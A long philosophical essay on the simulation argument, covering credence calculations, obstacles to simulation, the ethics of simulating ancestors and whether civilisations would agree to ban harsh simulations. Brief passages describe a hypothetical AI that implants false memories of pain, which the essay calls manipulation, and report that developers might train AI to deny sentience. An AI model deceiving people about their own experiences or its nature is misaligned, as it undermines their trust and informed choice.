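The 49.5 per cent figure assumes that our existence is not evidence about whether restraint holds. Under the self-indication assumption, it is evidence, because we should favour each hypothesis in proportion to how many observers like us would exist if it were true.

Perfect restraint gives one history per civilisation, and R = 100 gives 101. The even odds therefore become 101 to 1 against restraint, and the credence that we live in an amoral simulation rises to 100/102, or 98 per cent. Averaging R first gives the same answer, as it does whenever both hypotheses contain the same number of unsimulated people.

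On this view, a shared cause is much less reassuring. If R would be 100 without restraint, the credence falls below 1 per cent only when the probability that restraint fails is below about one in 10,000. If R would be 100,000, that probability must be below about one in ten million.

Supporters of the assumption argue that the more people there are like us, the more chances there are for someone to have our experiences. Critics reply that a philosopher could then settle a dispute in cosmology without making any observations, by choosing whichever theory predicts more people. If the critics are right, our existence gives us no reason to change the even odds.

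### How Kipping gets one half

Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, reaches a figure close to 49.5 per cent by much the same route. Kipping, an astronomer, combines Bostrom's first two propositions into the hypothesis that nobody ever simulates conscious beings. He compares this with the hypothesis that somebody does, and gives each a probability of one half. On the second hypothesis, one unsimulated civilisation creates a set of simulated worlds, some of these create more, and the process continues until the computing power available is too small. If there are N_sim simulated worlds in total, the chance that ours is the unsimulated one is 1/(N_sim + 1). Averaging over the two hypotheses gives

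P(unsimulated) = 1/2 + 1/(2(N_sim + 1))

With 100 simulated worlds, the probability that we are not simulated is 50.5 per cent, which leaves 49.5 per cent for being simulated. Adding more worlds moves both numbers towards one half. Kipping repeats the calculation to account for our not having created any such simulations ourselves, and the result changes very little.

Kipping concludes that the probability that we are simulated is at most one half. But that limit comes from the even odds he starts with. Someone who began 90 per cent confident that simulations exist would end up just under 90 per cent confident of being in one, and someone who divided their credence evenly among Bostrom's three propositions would end up near one third. Kipping says that even odds may favour the simulation hypothesis too much, because it is more complex. He also treats our existence as thinking beings as certain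 on both hypotheses, which a supporter of the self-indication assumption would reject.

Kipping calculates that the odds that we are simulated would change completely if we began running such simulations ourselves. That would disprove the hypothesis that nobody runs them, and nearly all the worlds that run simulations would themselves be simulated. This result depends on simulations containing further simulations. If simulators never allow that, only unsimulated civilisations can run simulations, so running one would prove that we were not simulated.

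Thomas also denies that finding simulations must make us more likely to be simulated. He gives an example in which an unsimulated world creates 100 simulated worlds, each of which creates 100 more. About 99 per cent of the simulated worlds contain no simulations, so finding some in our world would be evidence that we are unsimulated. The odds of being simulated would fall from 10,100:1 to 100:1, though Kipping's conclusion would still hold.

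### What Thomas's expected ratio adds

Thomas's main argument that we are probably simulated does not assume that simulated people are likely to outnumber unsimulated ones. He first supposes that we are unsimulated, because otherwise our evidence about computers and human motives would not apply to the world where the first simulations would run. On that supposition, he considers the expected number of simulated people for each unsimulated person.

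His example gives a 90 per cent chance, if we are unsimulated, that there are no simulated people like us, and a 10 per cent chance that there are 100 for every unsimulated person. The expected ratio is 10. He then compares three possibilities:

- There are no simulations, and we are unsimulated. Give this a weight of 9.
- There are many simulations, and we are unsimulated. This is nine times less likely, so its weight is 1.
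- There are many simulations, and we are in one. Since simulated people outnumber the others by 100 to 1, its weight is 100.

The odds are 100 to 10, so we are at least ten times as likely to be simulated as not, even though we started out 90 per cent sure that an unsimulated world like ours would contain no simulations. Thomas proves that, in general, the odds of being simulated are at least as high as the expected ratio.

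On this argument, even odds of perfect restraint barely lower the credence that we live in an amoral simulation. Suppose that, on the condition that we are unsimulated, we consider perfect restraint and R = 100 equally likely. The three weights are then 1, 1 and 100, which gives a credence of 98 per cent. The earlier calculation gave 49.5 per cent because it applied the even odds without assuming that we are unsimulated. Someone who started with those odds and then learned that they were unsimulated would become 99 per cent confident of perfect restraint. The two answers differ because they start from different beliefs about what unsimulated civilisations do.

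We can accept Thomas's mathematics and still resist his conclusion. If there are 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one, then we must be 100 times as likely to be simulated as unsimulated. The mathematics allows us to meet this requirement either by becoming nearly certain that we are simulated or by becoming more doubtful that an unsimulated civilisation like ours would ever run many simulations. The second choice is awkward, though, because we would be raising our confidence in restraint or extinction without having learned anything new about how civilisations behave.

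Thomas's argument also requires that, once we know we are living on something like twenty-first-century Earth, nothing else we know bears much on whether we are simulated. He discusses a possible exception: our universe seems to be vast and mostly lifeless, while simulators might save effort by building only a small inhabited region. If we really know that our universe is vast, that is evidence against our being in one of these small simulations. Thomas tentatively replies that we may know only how the universe appears, and a small simulation could appear the same.

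### Other obstacles to simulation

Restraint is only one thing that could keep the number of simulated people low. In *Précis of Reality+*, Chalmers calls such obstacles "sim blockers". His list includes Bostrom's two, early extinction and the choice not to simulate. It also includes the possibilities that simulated beings cannot be intelligent or cannot be conscious, that simulations need too much computing power, and that simulators will avoid making conscious beings. In the last case, a civilisation might run thousands of histories full of people who behave as we do but feel nothing, and those simulations would not be amoral even if the simulators cared about nobody.

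Many of these obstacles, such as computers being unable to host conscious minds, would affect every civilisation. They therefore limit our credence in the same way as perfect restraint, and a larger N_A doesn't help overcome them.

In his reply to Godfrey-Smith, Chalmers imagines a sceptic who gives only a 10 per cent chance that conscious humanlike simulations are possible, and a 10 per cent chance that unsimulated beings will create many of them. If these are independent, there is still a 1 per cent chance that most humanlike beings are simulated, which Chalmers thinks is enough to take the idea seriously. If the two doubts have a common source, the chance could be as high as 10 per cent. Chalmers's own figure of at least about 25 per cent and the roughly 20 per cent that *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* attributes to Bostrom as of 2005 both include humane simulations, so the credence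 for amoral ones should be lower.

Chalmers's online appendices add the possibility that we are alone. If ours is the only humanlike civilisation and it happens never to simulate anyone, there is no need for thousands of alien societies to make the same choice. He finds this more plausible in advance than a rule that nearly every civilisation follows. If we are alone and become posthuman, f_A will be either 0 or 1, depending on whether we run ancestor simulations.

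### Whether curiosity would run out

Amoral simulators might each run far fewer simulations than the million or billion assumed in the examples so far. A historian might run the fall of Rome a dozen times, learn what there is to learn and move on. This is a milder form of the loss of interest that Bostrom considered.

A low N_A would make a large difference. If f_P = 0.1 and one survivor in a thousand is willing to run amoral simulations (f_A = 0.001), the amoral share stays below 1 per cent as long as N_A is below about 100. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* suggests that even conservative estimates of how many simulations willing civilisations would run make it highly probable that we are simulated, but this is true only if enough civilisations are willing. With the values above, a conservative 100 simulations per willing civilisation leaves the probability at about 1 per cent.

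Boredom alone would not be enough restraint, however. If every posthuman civilisation lost interest after just one amoral simulation, R would be 0.1 and the share 9 per cent. If each ran ten, the share would be 50 per cent.

The objection also has to apply to the most prolific simulators, not just the typical ones, because N_A is an average. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 amoral simulators stop after ten runs, and the last one runs a billion. The average is still about a million. Within a civilisation, other historians can still start simulations after one has satisfied their own curiosity. If a billion people each ran one simulation, that would make a billion simulations. They might share recordings instead, which is quite likely if all they want is to see what happened.

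Researchers who want to know how often something happens need many more runs. To estimate the frequency of a kind of war that breaks out in one history out of a thousand, with a standard error of about 10 per cent of the true value, they would need roughly 100,000 independent histories. They would need new sets to see how the frequency changes with different leaders, climates or weapons. Such work does not depend on curiosity about any particular past. Simpler models might be enough for some of it, but if the rest requires conscious people, a researcher who gives them no moral weight could have good reason to run far more than 100 simulations.

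## Would it be wrong to simulate one's ancestors?

A researcher who gave simulated people moral weight might refuse to run those histories, or might run them with regret. The extinction-or-alignment argument relies on the makers' morality to forbid amoral simulations, and any morality that gives simulated people weight forbids ignoring them. But a simulator could consider the inhabitants, decide that the project was worth their suffering, and run the same plagues and wars. A morality would therefore prevent worlds like ours only if it forbade running such histories at all.

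Whether it would be wrong depends first on whether simulated people matter morally. Chalmers, in *Reality+*, argues that they matter as much as we do. He thinks that consciousness gives a being moral status, meaning that others must take its welfare into account. If simulated people are conscious as we are, it would therefore be wrong to kill five of them to save one ordinary human. Anyone who disagrees can imagine that we are simulated and that our simulators want to kill five of us to save one of their own. Peter Singer, the philosopher of animal welfare, uses a narrower test, the capacity to suffer or to enjoy life, which people in an ancestor simulation would also meet.

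### Suffering, deception and consent

Critics accuse simulators of inflicting suffering, of deceiving the inhabitants about their world, and of creating people for other people's purposes without their consent.

In *The Ethics of a Simulated Universe*, the blogger Rick Searle (2013) applies American rules for animal experiments to the suffering in ancestor simulations. An experiment must be able to produce new information, teach something that no alternative method could, yield important knowledge and treat the animals humanely. Searle thinks an ancestor simulation would probably meet only the first requirement. Someone fascinated by the Battle of Gettysburg might want to walk through a simulation of it, but the simulated soldiers would not have to feel pain during amputations.

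This assumes that simulated soldiers could behave realistically without feeling anything, which Bostrom says is not obviously possible. If it isn't possible, the visitor has to choose between crude soldiers and soldiers in real agony. Searle may also underestimate the value of the research, such as a statistical study of wars, though such a study would still fail the requirement of humane treatment.

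A simulator might blame the inhabitants, who start the wars of their own free will. Searle answers with an argument from the seventeenth-century philosopher Pierre Bayle. Children need freedom to grow up, but a parent who gives a child freedom knowing that it will end in the child's death is negligent. Free will also doesn't excuse the simulator for earthquakes. Schwitzgebel argues that creators owe their creatures benevolence because they are responsible for the creatures' existence and for how happy or miserable they are. A child's death from neglect is worse than the same death from an accident nobody could have foreseen.

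The charge of deception is less serious if everyone shares the same simulation. Dainton points out in *Natural evil* that the inhabitants really meet one another, and that the table across the room is there for anyone who looks. They are wrong about what the table is made of, but so was everyone before atomic physics. A person whose family and friends are only appearances is much worse off. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2017) imagines an emulated human in an isolated computer who seems to be surrounded by other people, and mentions the objection that such a deceived life might have no value, whatever the person believes. An ancestor simulation with a full population avoids this objection. It still misleads its inhabitants about their past and why they exist, and the simulators could hardly correct them without spoiling the experiment, since a simulated 1850 whose inhabitants knew the truth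 would no longer resemble the real one.

Nobody can consent to being created. *On the Consent-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism* (Magnusson, 2026) describes how some philosophers use this fact to argue against having children. They argue that we may sometimes harm people without their consent to save them from something worse, such as by breaking an unconscious driver's arm while pulling them from a burning car. But people who do not exist are in no danger, so creating them does not save them from anything. Sentience Institute suggests that simulated tests could make it easier for participants to consent. That could work for volunteers who enter a simulation, but not for people who begin their lives inside one.

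The simulation's purpose also matters. Popular Science's *What are the ethics of creating new life in a simulated universe?* describes simulating two societies with different health systems to help decide which system is better. If the simulated patients are conscious, those in the worse system suffer so that somebody else can choose a policy. Parents often have selfish reasons for wanting a child too, but unlike an amoral simulator, they usually go on to look after the child for its own sake.

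### Pearce's case that nobody would bring suffering back

The British philosopher David Pearce wants humanity to abolish suffering in all sentient life. On his website, HedWeb, he answers the objection that our descendants will bring suffering back by simulating their ancestors. He doubts that digital computers could be conscious, but sets this aside to ask why a civilisation that had abolished suffering would choose to recreate it.

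Pearce thinks the project sounds reasonable only when a neutral phrase like "running an ancestor simulation" makes it sound like research. Running one would mean recreating Auschwitz, slavery and child abuse, perhaps many times over. Nobody would choose to repeat their last toothache, he says, let alone all the pain in history. He also expects posthumans to understand other minds far better than we do, and finds it inconceivable that anyone who knew what it was like to be burned as a witch would make it happen again.

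Pearce's description is accurate but leaves a lot out. The simulation would also recreate weddings, friendships and the first performance of every symphony. Having a child sounds terrible too if described as creating somebody who will fall ill and die. Still, simulators who accepted Pearce's description could not pretend they were only processing data. His point about understanding is weaker, because a skilled torturer may understand pain very well. Pearce admits that his argument is "long on rhetorical questions and short on definitive proof".

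A critic could reply that we cannot understand posthuman motives. Pearce answers that we would then have no reason to expect ancestor simulations in particular, since they would be one of an immense number of options. This is a fair point, but some motives for simulating, such as prediction, depend little on a civilisation's tastes.

Pearce's philosophy does not oppose simulation in general. Lyons (2013), in *Abolition and the Simulation Argument*, agrees that a society committed to Pearce's philosophy could not recreate our era, but wonders whether it would have a duty to simulate as many long and blissful lives as possible.

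### Is humanity's existence a reason to repeat it?

Bostrom doubted that ancestor simulations are wrong, on the grounds that we tend to see humanity's existence as a great good. Pearce attributes this view partly to status quo bias, a preference for whatever already exists. We look after children with genetic diseases, for example, but do not set out to create more of them.

Even without any bias, being glad that something exists is different from thinking that somebody should have brought it about. A woman whose parents met in a refugee camp can be glad to be alive without approving of the war that drove them there. Similarly, we can value humanity and still think it would be wrong to recreate its history.

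Bostrom's point is stronger from the perspective of the people being simulated. Most people don't think their parents wronged them by having them, and it seems odd to insist that a simulator wronged the inhabitants by creating them if most of them would say their lives were worth having.

### The comparison with having children

Parents knowingly create people who will suffer and die, so many objections to simulating people also count against having children. *Anti-natalism and the Creation of Artificial Minds* (Chomanski 2021) examines three arguments against creating AI that might be conscious, and finds that each, applied consistently, would make human procreation morally problematic at best. Anyone who accepts parenthood but rejects ancestor simulations has to find a relevant difference. Carrier's answer was that simulators choose the world they create people in, while parents have only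 one available.

Another difference may be whether the created people will be glad to exist. Daniel Pallies, in *Pessimism and Procreation*, argues that having children could often be permissible even if life were bad for people on balance. He imagines someone who wants to wake their sick father to watch a meteor shower. The lost sleep will leave the father worse off overall, but his child knows him well enough to expect that he will be glad he was woken, and this weakens the reason against waking him. Parents can likewise expect their children to be glad to exist.

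Simulators could expect most of the people in a human history to approve of having been created. But if they were replaying a known history, they would also know about the exceptions. Parents accept a small risk that their child will have a terrible life, whereas the simulators would know which children would die in pain, many of them before they were old enough to approve of anything. They would be creating those children anyway, for the sake of the rest or for the data.

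Lang defends parenthood but opposes creating sentient AI. Parents can reasonably expect their child to endorse having been created without being deluded about it, and Lang argues that the makers of sentient AI cannot. People in an ancestor simulation fall somewhere in between. They have human minds, so most would probably value their lives, but they are mistaken about where their world came from. If we learned tomorrow that we were simulated, many of us would still be glad to have lived. A father might feel differently if he learned that the simulators could have cured his daughter's leukaemia but chose not to, in order to keep the statistics realistic.

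### What the main moral views imply

According to total utilitarianism, we should produce the greatest possible sum of welfare, counting happiness as positive and suffering as negative. Nobody has measured this balance for human history. If a history like ours contains more happiness than suffering, simulating it is better than leaving the computer idle, and even obligatory if there is no better use for the machine. Such an obligation would be unusual, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* notes that secular debates mostly ask whether creating people is impermissible, not whether it is obligatory. If suffering exceeds happiness, total utilitarianism forbids the simulation unless it does enough good elsewhere.

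Running the same history many times raises a further problem for this view. Kent asks whether living an identical life N times is N times as valuable as living it once, or only about as valuable. If repetition adds nothing, a million identical histories are worth no more than one, but the repeated suffering also adds no further harm. This question does not arise if the histories differ, as a researcher would need them to for statistics.

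Other views give extra weight to suffering. A total utilitarian would score a history with 100 units of happiness and 60 of suffering at plus 40. If suffering counts double, the score is 100 minus 120, or minus 20, and running the history is worse than doing nothing. Some people hold that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering such as torture. They would reject any faithful copy of our past, though they might accept a world with nothing worse than toothache. The strictest view is that happiness cannot make up for any suffering, which would rule out even the world with toothache. On all of these views, a simulation could still be acceptable if it prevented even more suffering elsewhere.

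Uncertainty about who is conscious is another reason for caution. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning of a "suffering explosion", in which people create huge numbers of artificial minds without being able to tell reliably whether those minds are suffering. Someone who prioritises preventing suffering might therefore refuse to run even a simulation that would probably contain no conscious people.

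Many people think we have a strong reason not to create somebody who would be miserable, but no duty to create somebody just because they would be happy. The implication for simulators depends on whether happy lives can make up for miserable ones. If they can't, the miserable lives in a history like ours count against simulating it, and the happy ones don't count in its favour. Even if only one person in a thousand had a life not worth living, a history of 100 billion people would contain 100 million such lives. By this reasoning, it would also be wrong for humanity to keep having children, since some of them are bound to be miserable. One can avoid that conclusion by holding that happy lives may offset miserable ones even though there is no duty to create them. A simulator may then run a history like ours but does not have to.

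David Benatar defends a stricter asymmetry. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses it. Since every human life contains some real harm, he concludes that it is always better not to create one. That rules out simulating ancestors as well as having children. But a simulator, unlike a parent, might be able to create people who never came to any harm, and Benatar's argument would not count against creating them.

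On rights-based views, a simulation can be wrong because of what the simulator does to each person, however much good it produces in total. In *Here's not looking at you, kid*, Hereth and Ferrucci (2021) argue that having children in the actual world always violates the right to physical security that those children will later have. If they are right, simulating a history full of injuries and disease violates the same right for billions of people. The objection would not apply to a simulated world without bodily harm.

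A more moderate rights theory could allow parents to take ordinary risks with their children's safety and still condemn most simulators. Parents cannot stop the wars their children live through, but a simulator usually could. How closely the simulation follows the past also matters. In an exact replay, the simulator ensures that every massacre happens again. In a simulation that starts in the Stone Age and then develops freely, the simulator only foresees massacres and declines to intervene. A believer in rights would probably call the first an attack on the victims and the second gross neglect. Ending either simulation for good would kill everyone in it, so a simulator who respected a right to life could not simply delete it once the research was finished.

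### Using the computer for happier worlds

Even someone who thinks a history like ours is better than nothing has to consider what else the simulators could run. Pearce points out that, unless their resources are infinite, every simulation takes the place of another. A benevolent simulator could use the same computing power to create the best possible worlds, and ours is plainly not one of them.

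A computer might have enough capacity left to simulate 1,000 histories of 100 billion people each. If the average life in a history like ours is worth 2 units of welfare, the 1,000 histories are worth 200 trillion units. If the average life in a happier world is worth 10, the same number of lives is worth 1,000 trillion. For a total utilitarian, faithful histories would be the better choice only if simulating a happy life took more than five times as much computing power as simulating a life like ours. The gap in welfare could be much larger. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* observes that human biology limits how long we live and how much joy we can feel, and that these limits may loosen for digital minds.

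The objection has less force for people who do not think they must always do as much good as possible. Most of us do not believe a couple must have the happiest child they could. The people in a happier world would also be different people, so nobody in our history could complain of being left out of it. A simulator who did not feel obliged to do the most good might use most of a computer to simulate paradises and the rest to run one human history.

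That simulator would still have to explain why the simulated history had to include smallpox. Removing the disease would take hardly any extra computing power, so the simulator could not use the usual excuse of limited resources. The only good reason to keep it would be to match the real past, and the simulation would then need a purpose that a gentler history could not serve.

### Resurrecting the dead and leaving pain unfelt

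Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risk, has proposed such a purpose. In an online discussion of the simulation argument, he suggested that a friendly AI might use all the surviving data to simulate all of history and bring back everyone who has ever lived. In his model, people can return only by living through their lives again, before going on to an endless happy life in the real world. He acknowledges that this model may be incorrect, since language models can already imitate people from the past without simulating their lives.

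*Very accurate ancestor simulation* defends a similar plan on utilitarian grounds. It proposes recording the state of the Earth's particles and calculating backwards to recover the minds of the dead. The essay gives three answers to the objection that this would be cruel. The suffering has already happened once. The simulation could run in reverse, so that people would wake at the end of their lives with their suffering already over. Even if they had to suffer again, the happiness that followed would be far greater.

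The first answer works only if repeating an identical experience does no further harm, a question Kent leaves open. The second assumes that a brain simulated backwards would not feel the pain along the way, and nobody knows whether it would. But if the method can recover a mind at the moment of death, perhaps nobody would have to relive anything. The third answer is sound utilitarian reasoning, but only if the happiness depends on the suffering.

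In the same discussion, a participant called Dakara disputed that it does, asking why a friendly AI would not resurrect people directly into worlds without suffering, or create new happy people instead, since creating two happy people might be better than resurrecting one person into a world like ours. Turchin answered that humans value bringing back the dead, and that worrying about the suffering of anyone we create leads to opposing childbirth as well. Dakara also raised the possibility that the resurrected people would be new people with the memories of the dead, in which case the AI would have used more resources to create fewer people who suffered more.

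Turchin also suggests, with colleagues in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019), that a benevolent AI could switch off a person's experience whenever pain passed a certain threshold. The body would still scream and the person would later remember the agony, but nobody would have felt it. This depends on the same doubtful assumption as Searle's painless soldiers, that a simulated human can behave normally without being conscious. Bostrom mentions a variant that might avoid this problem, in which simulators skip part of a person's life and fill the gap with false memories.

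Dakara asked why the switch would work only for extreme pain and not for a broken leg or dental surgery without anaesthetic. Turchin replied that people overestimate how bad lesser suffering is, though he called this a personal view. Dakara also mentioned women with endometriosis, a disease of the tissue that lines the womb, who had written that the pain made them want to die. Turchin said that a woman could have sent those messages while unconscious, and that the AI could give her the memory afterwards. To Dakara this looked like manipulation, and an AI willing to do that could instead remove the pain entirely, or tell people the truth and let them choose whether to stay.

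The proposal therefore reduces the suffering but makes the deception worse, because people would be wrong about their own pasts as well as about what their world was made of. Most of us would probably prefer a false memory of torture to real torture, but the AI would also be offering the option of neither.

Turchin also ran an online poll asking what kind of beings people would want in a simulation they owned. It had 11 votes when he reported the results: eight for conscious beings whose suffering stops at some level, two for conscious beings without that protection, and one for not creating a simulation.

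### Which moralities would rule out a world like ours

Benatar's asymmetry, strict rights to physical security and the belief that nothing can make up for extreme suffering all rule out a faithful copy of human history. These views would still allow simulations of people whose lives were gentle enough, but a strict requirement of consent would rule out creating anyone. Total utilitarianism does not object in principle to a history like ours, but in practice it would nearly always require the simulator to run something happier. The exceptions are histories that achieve some great good that happier worlds could not, such as resurrecting the dead or protecting a much larger population.

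The more permissive views, which let good lives offset bad ones and do not require the best possible world, rule out only careless simulations. But a careful simulator would remove every disease and disaster that the simulation's purpose did not need, and for most purposes the resulting world would be much less harsh than ours. If civilisations held these views and acted on them, a world as harsh as ours would need a purpose that depended on its harshness and was more important than a historian's wish to see how Rome fell.

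## Would civilisations agree on a ban and enforce it?

A morality that forbids harsh simulations will make them rare only if nearly every civilisation adopts it and can stop the people who ignore it. Civilisations might also hold back for non-moral reasons, such as boredom with simulations or fear of whoever could be simulating them. Even if most civilisations held back for one of these reasons, a few exceptions would be enough to create millions of amoral simulations.

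### Moral agreement

Gualeni (2021), in *A Theodicy for Artificial Universes*, proposes a "posthuman morality hypothesis" that a technologically advanced civilisation is also likely to be morally advanced. Such a civilisation would consider it a basic duty to protect any being with interests of its own, biological or digital.

Gualeni cites a trend in recent philosophy as evidence. In 2014, for example, Erica Neely argued that machines could belong to the moral community if they had interests such as keeping their autonomy and continuing to exist unharmed. If philosophers already think this way about machines that nobody has built, a civilisation with long experience of simulations and time to make laws about them might well go further.

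Gualeni compares his hypothesis to perfect being theology, which defines God as perfect in every respect and infers that God must be good. But nobody defines an advanced civilisation as perfect. He also sets aside evil, deranged or careless creators as possible but philosophically uninteresting, so his hypothesis doesn't estimate how common they would be. Even his benevolent creators might run a world full of suffering if they expected the knowledge it produced to do more good than harm. The inhabitants might not notice any difference from an amoral simulation, but theirs would not be amoral, because its creators would have weighed their interests.

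The hypothesis fits a familiar reading of history, in which people gradually extend moral concern to those they used to exclude, such as slaves, women and, to some extent, animals. Leibo and colleagues (2026) go further in *Artificial Persons*, arguing that even an AI with no experiences could in principle have moral status. The case for people in an ancestor simulation is much easier to make, because they are conscious and think as we do.

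*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, gives reasons to doubt that this trend will continue by itself. Liberal values may have spread through historical accident, because they suit industrial economies, or because countries that trade with one another have reasons to conform. None of these explanations gives reason to expect more progress. If equality spread because it suits industrial economies, for instance, it may not last in an economy that no longer needs human labour. The trend is also uneven. Factory farming did not exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year.

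Forethought adds that many excluded groups won better treatment through their own protests, strikes and political movements. Chickens can't do this, and engineers could design digital minds that never complain. Simulated people would complain, as we do, but going on strike wouldn't put pressure on simulators who have no use for their labour.

Commercial interests could also slow the trend. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that developers may train AI systems to deny that they are sentient or to say that they prefer servitude, whether or not these claims are true. An ancestor simulation would not be realistic if its inhabitants said such things. But a society that had relied on AI servants trained this way for centuries might have stopped asking whether digital minds matter.

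Researchers already run small artificial societies. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) put five AI agents based on language models into a simulated economy for up to 30 days. The agents had instructions to stay active. They spent energy whenever they generated text, earned it by answering exam questions and shut down when it ran out. Only a donation from another agent could revive them. When their goal was to maximise the group's energy, some gave away so much that they shut down. The researchers use "survival" as an analogy and do not mean that the agents are living organisms, but this leaves open whether the agents have interests.

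This shows very little about posthumans. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds no clear evidence either way on whether today's models have welfare, so the researchers may have been right to treat their agents as ordinary software. Someone running an ancestor simulation would have much stronger reasons to think its inhabitants were conscious. At most, the example suggests that people can build a society around the threat of shutdown without first settling whether shutdown would harm its members.

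### Would intelligence lead to the same morality?

Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them, offers a stronger reason to expect agreement. If it is a fact that ignoring simulated people's suffering is wrong, every sufficiently intelligent civilisation might discover it, just as every civilisation that does mathematics discovers prime numbers. The same discovery would then restrain civilisations everywhere, possibly without exception.

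The orthogonality thesis challenges this. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines it as the claim that, in principle and with few exceptions, an agent of any given intelligence could have any final goal whatever. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A superintelligent AI might use that skill only to count the grains of sand on a beach.

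The thesis could be true even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them. An agent might be excellent at planning but unable to understand moral facts, or it might have another desire strong enough to override that motivation. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. We might call him irrational, but he could still be excellent at getting what he wants.

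However, the thesis is only about what is possible. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. Even if he is right, callous superintelligences might be very rare. Bostrom himself expects evolved social species to have some motives connected with cooperation, though an artificial mind need not have any. The thesis therefore refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees restraint, but it does not show how many civilisations will lack restraint.

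Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives a more practical reason for doubt. It tests the idea that any society that survives and is good enough will drift towards the best possible values by imagining an immortal dictator who controls everything. He might learn what is morally valuable and not care. Even if moral beliefs motivate people automatically, he could avoid learning anything that would change his plans. In a less centralised future, different groups could settle different parts of space and keep different values.

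Superintelligent advisers might not help much. Forethought points out that politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to achieve their aims, not whether the aims are mistaken. If moral realism is false, long reflection could even increase people's disagreement, just as two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions get further apart as they walk.

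These objections are less damaging to restraint than they first appear, because Forethought is asking whether societies will agree on something much harder, the best use of the universe's resources. Even two committed utilitarians could disagree about that if they had different views on which experiences are best. A ban on amoral simulations requires societies to agree only on one thing not to do, and people with very different ideas of the best future can agree that nobody should recreate the Black Death out of curiosity.

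Humans' lack of moral agreement so far is also weak evidence about posthumans. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom 2024) says that AI advisers and the ability to redesign oneself could still lead advanced societies towards shared values. So a widespread moral norm against amoral simulations is quite plausible. It is much less plausible that every powerful individual would accept the norm, and the dictator example shows that everyone else's beliefs would then matter little.

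### Loss of interest

Posthumans would not need a ban if they learned nothing from simulating their ancestors and could get pleasure more efficiently in other ways. Bostrom's version of this possibility requires almost all individuals in virtually all posthuman civilisations, not just most of them, to lose the desire to run ancestor simulations.

Suppose a posthuman civilisation contains 10 billion people who could each run a million histories. If only one in a billion still wants to, those ten enthusiasts would run 10 million simulations. Now suppose each person independently has the same small chance of being an amoral enthusiast. To meet the requirement from the earlier calculations, fewer than roughly one in 10 million civilisations could contain even one such person. Each person's chance would then have to be below one in 100 million billion, which is far rarer than any human taste.

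The calculation changes if everyone loses interest for the same reason. Perhaps all posthumans have AI systems that can already answer any question a simulation could. Then even a historian would have no more reason to run one than anybody else. This argument is most convincing for scientific motives. It is weaker for someone who wants to watch, own or walk around in a simulated world, because an AI's answers would not provide that.

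Other changes could make unusual tastes more common. Forethought expects some people with advanced technology to stay roughly human while others modify themselves into a vast range of forms. It also expects very rich people to spend more on whatever they never get enough of. Some will want to help others, but some might want to collect galaxies or build shrines to themselves. Someone who wanted ever more simulations of the Roman Empire would be another example.

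Posthumans might also create simulated people as a by-product of their own thinking. Forethought imagines each person running billions of processes of moral reflection, in which simulated versions of that person think for millions of years from different starting points. If these simulations were detailed enough, the people in them would be conscious. To learn how a different childhood would have changed their values, a person might have to simulate that childhood and everyone in it.

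If boredom doesn't put everyone off ancestor simulations, and even a few people who want to run them have the money, only a law or some other motive will stop them.

### Fear of the simulators

People who care nothing for others' lives might still avoid running simulations out of fear for their own. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* argues that simulators might shut down a world whose people start simulations of their own, and Greene (2020) gives a much fuller version of this argument in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*. Programmers today usually stop a program that threatens to exhaust a computer's resources, because stopping it is simpler and safer than changing it while it runs.

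Simulators could instead alter their simulated world so that its computers failed, or so that its people never wanted to build any. But Greene argues that if they were studying how history might have gone, such large changes would make the results irrelevant, giving them a reason to end the simulation. He also thinks we are most likely to be simulated when we are about to switch on an ancestor simulation, since by then we know that civilisations can reach that stage and want to run one.

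Greene's main example is Margaret, a computer scientist who writes a program that can run millions of simulations of her past. To prevent endless nesting, the program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run it. Once the program is ready, Margaret has to consider that she may be simulated herself. Greene gives running the program a value of 1 if she is unsimulated and −1 if she is simulated. Not running it is worth 0 either way.

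Margaret expects the other Margarets to reason as she does. Suppose there would be a million simulations. If every Margaret runs the program, only one of the 1,000,001 is unsimulated, and the expected value of running it is almost −1. But if they all refrain, the original does too, so there are no simulations and Margaret is unsimulated. The more certain she is that she will refrain, the safer it seems to run the program.

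Whether Margaret should run the program depends partly on which decision theory one accepts. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what we should expect to be true if we take it. Running the program would be strong evidence that Margaret is simulated, so under this theory she should not run it. Causal decision theory considers only what the action would bring about, given her current beliefs. Those beliefs change as she leans towards or away from running the program, and some causal theorists conclude that the theory cannot provide a stable answer. Greene thinks it would be irrational for her to run the program, and that she has little reason to write it.

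A real civilisation could not be sure that its simulators would shut it down. Greene replies that scientists do not run an experiment unless it is extremely unlikely to destroy us. If the safety review of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, had found even a 0.001 per cent chance of a giant implosion, the benefits would have had to be extreme for the work to continue. This describes cautious institutions well, but Greene also accepts that simulation technology might eventually become simple enough for individuals to decide for themselves, and individuals are not always cautious.

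People who are confident that they are unsimulated have much less reason to fear being shut down for running simulations. Suppose a civilisation thinks that losing its world would be a million times as bad as running its simulations would be good, and that if it is simulated, there is a one-in-ten chance that its simulators would shut it down for running them. Running them is then worth the risk only if the civilisation is at least about 99.999 per cent sure that it is unsimulated. Careful reasoners would rarely be that sure, but people can easily be overconfident.

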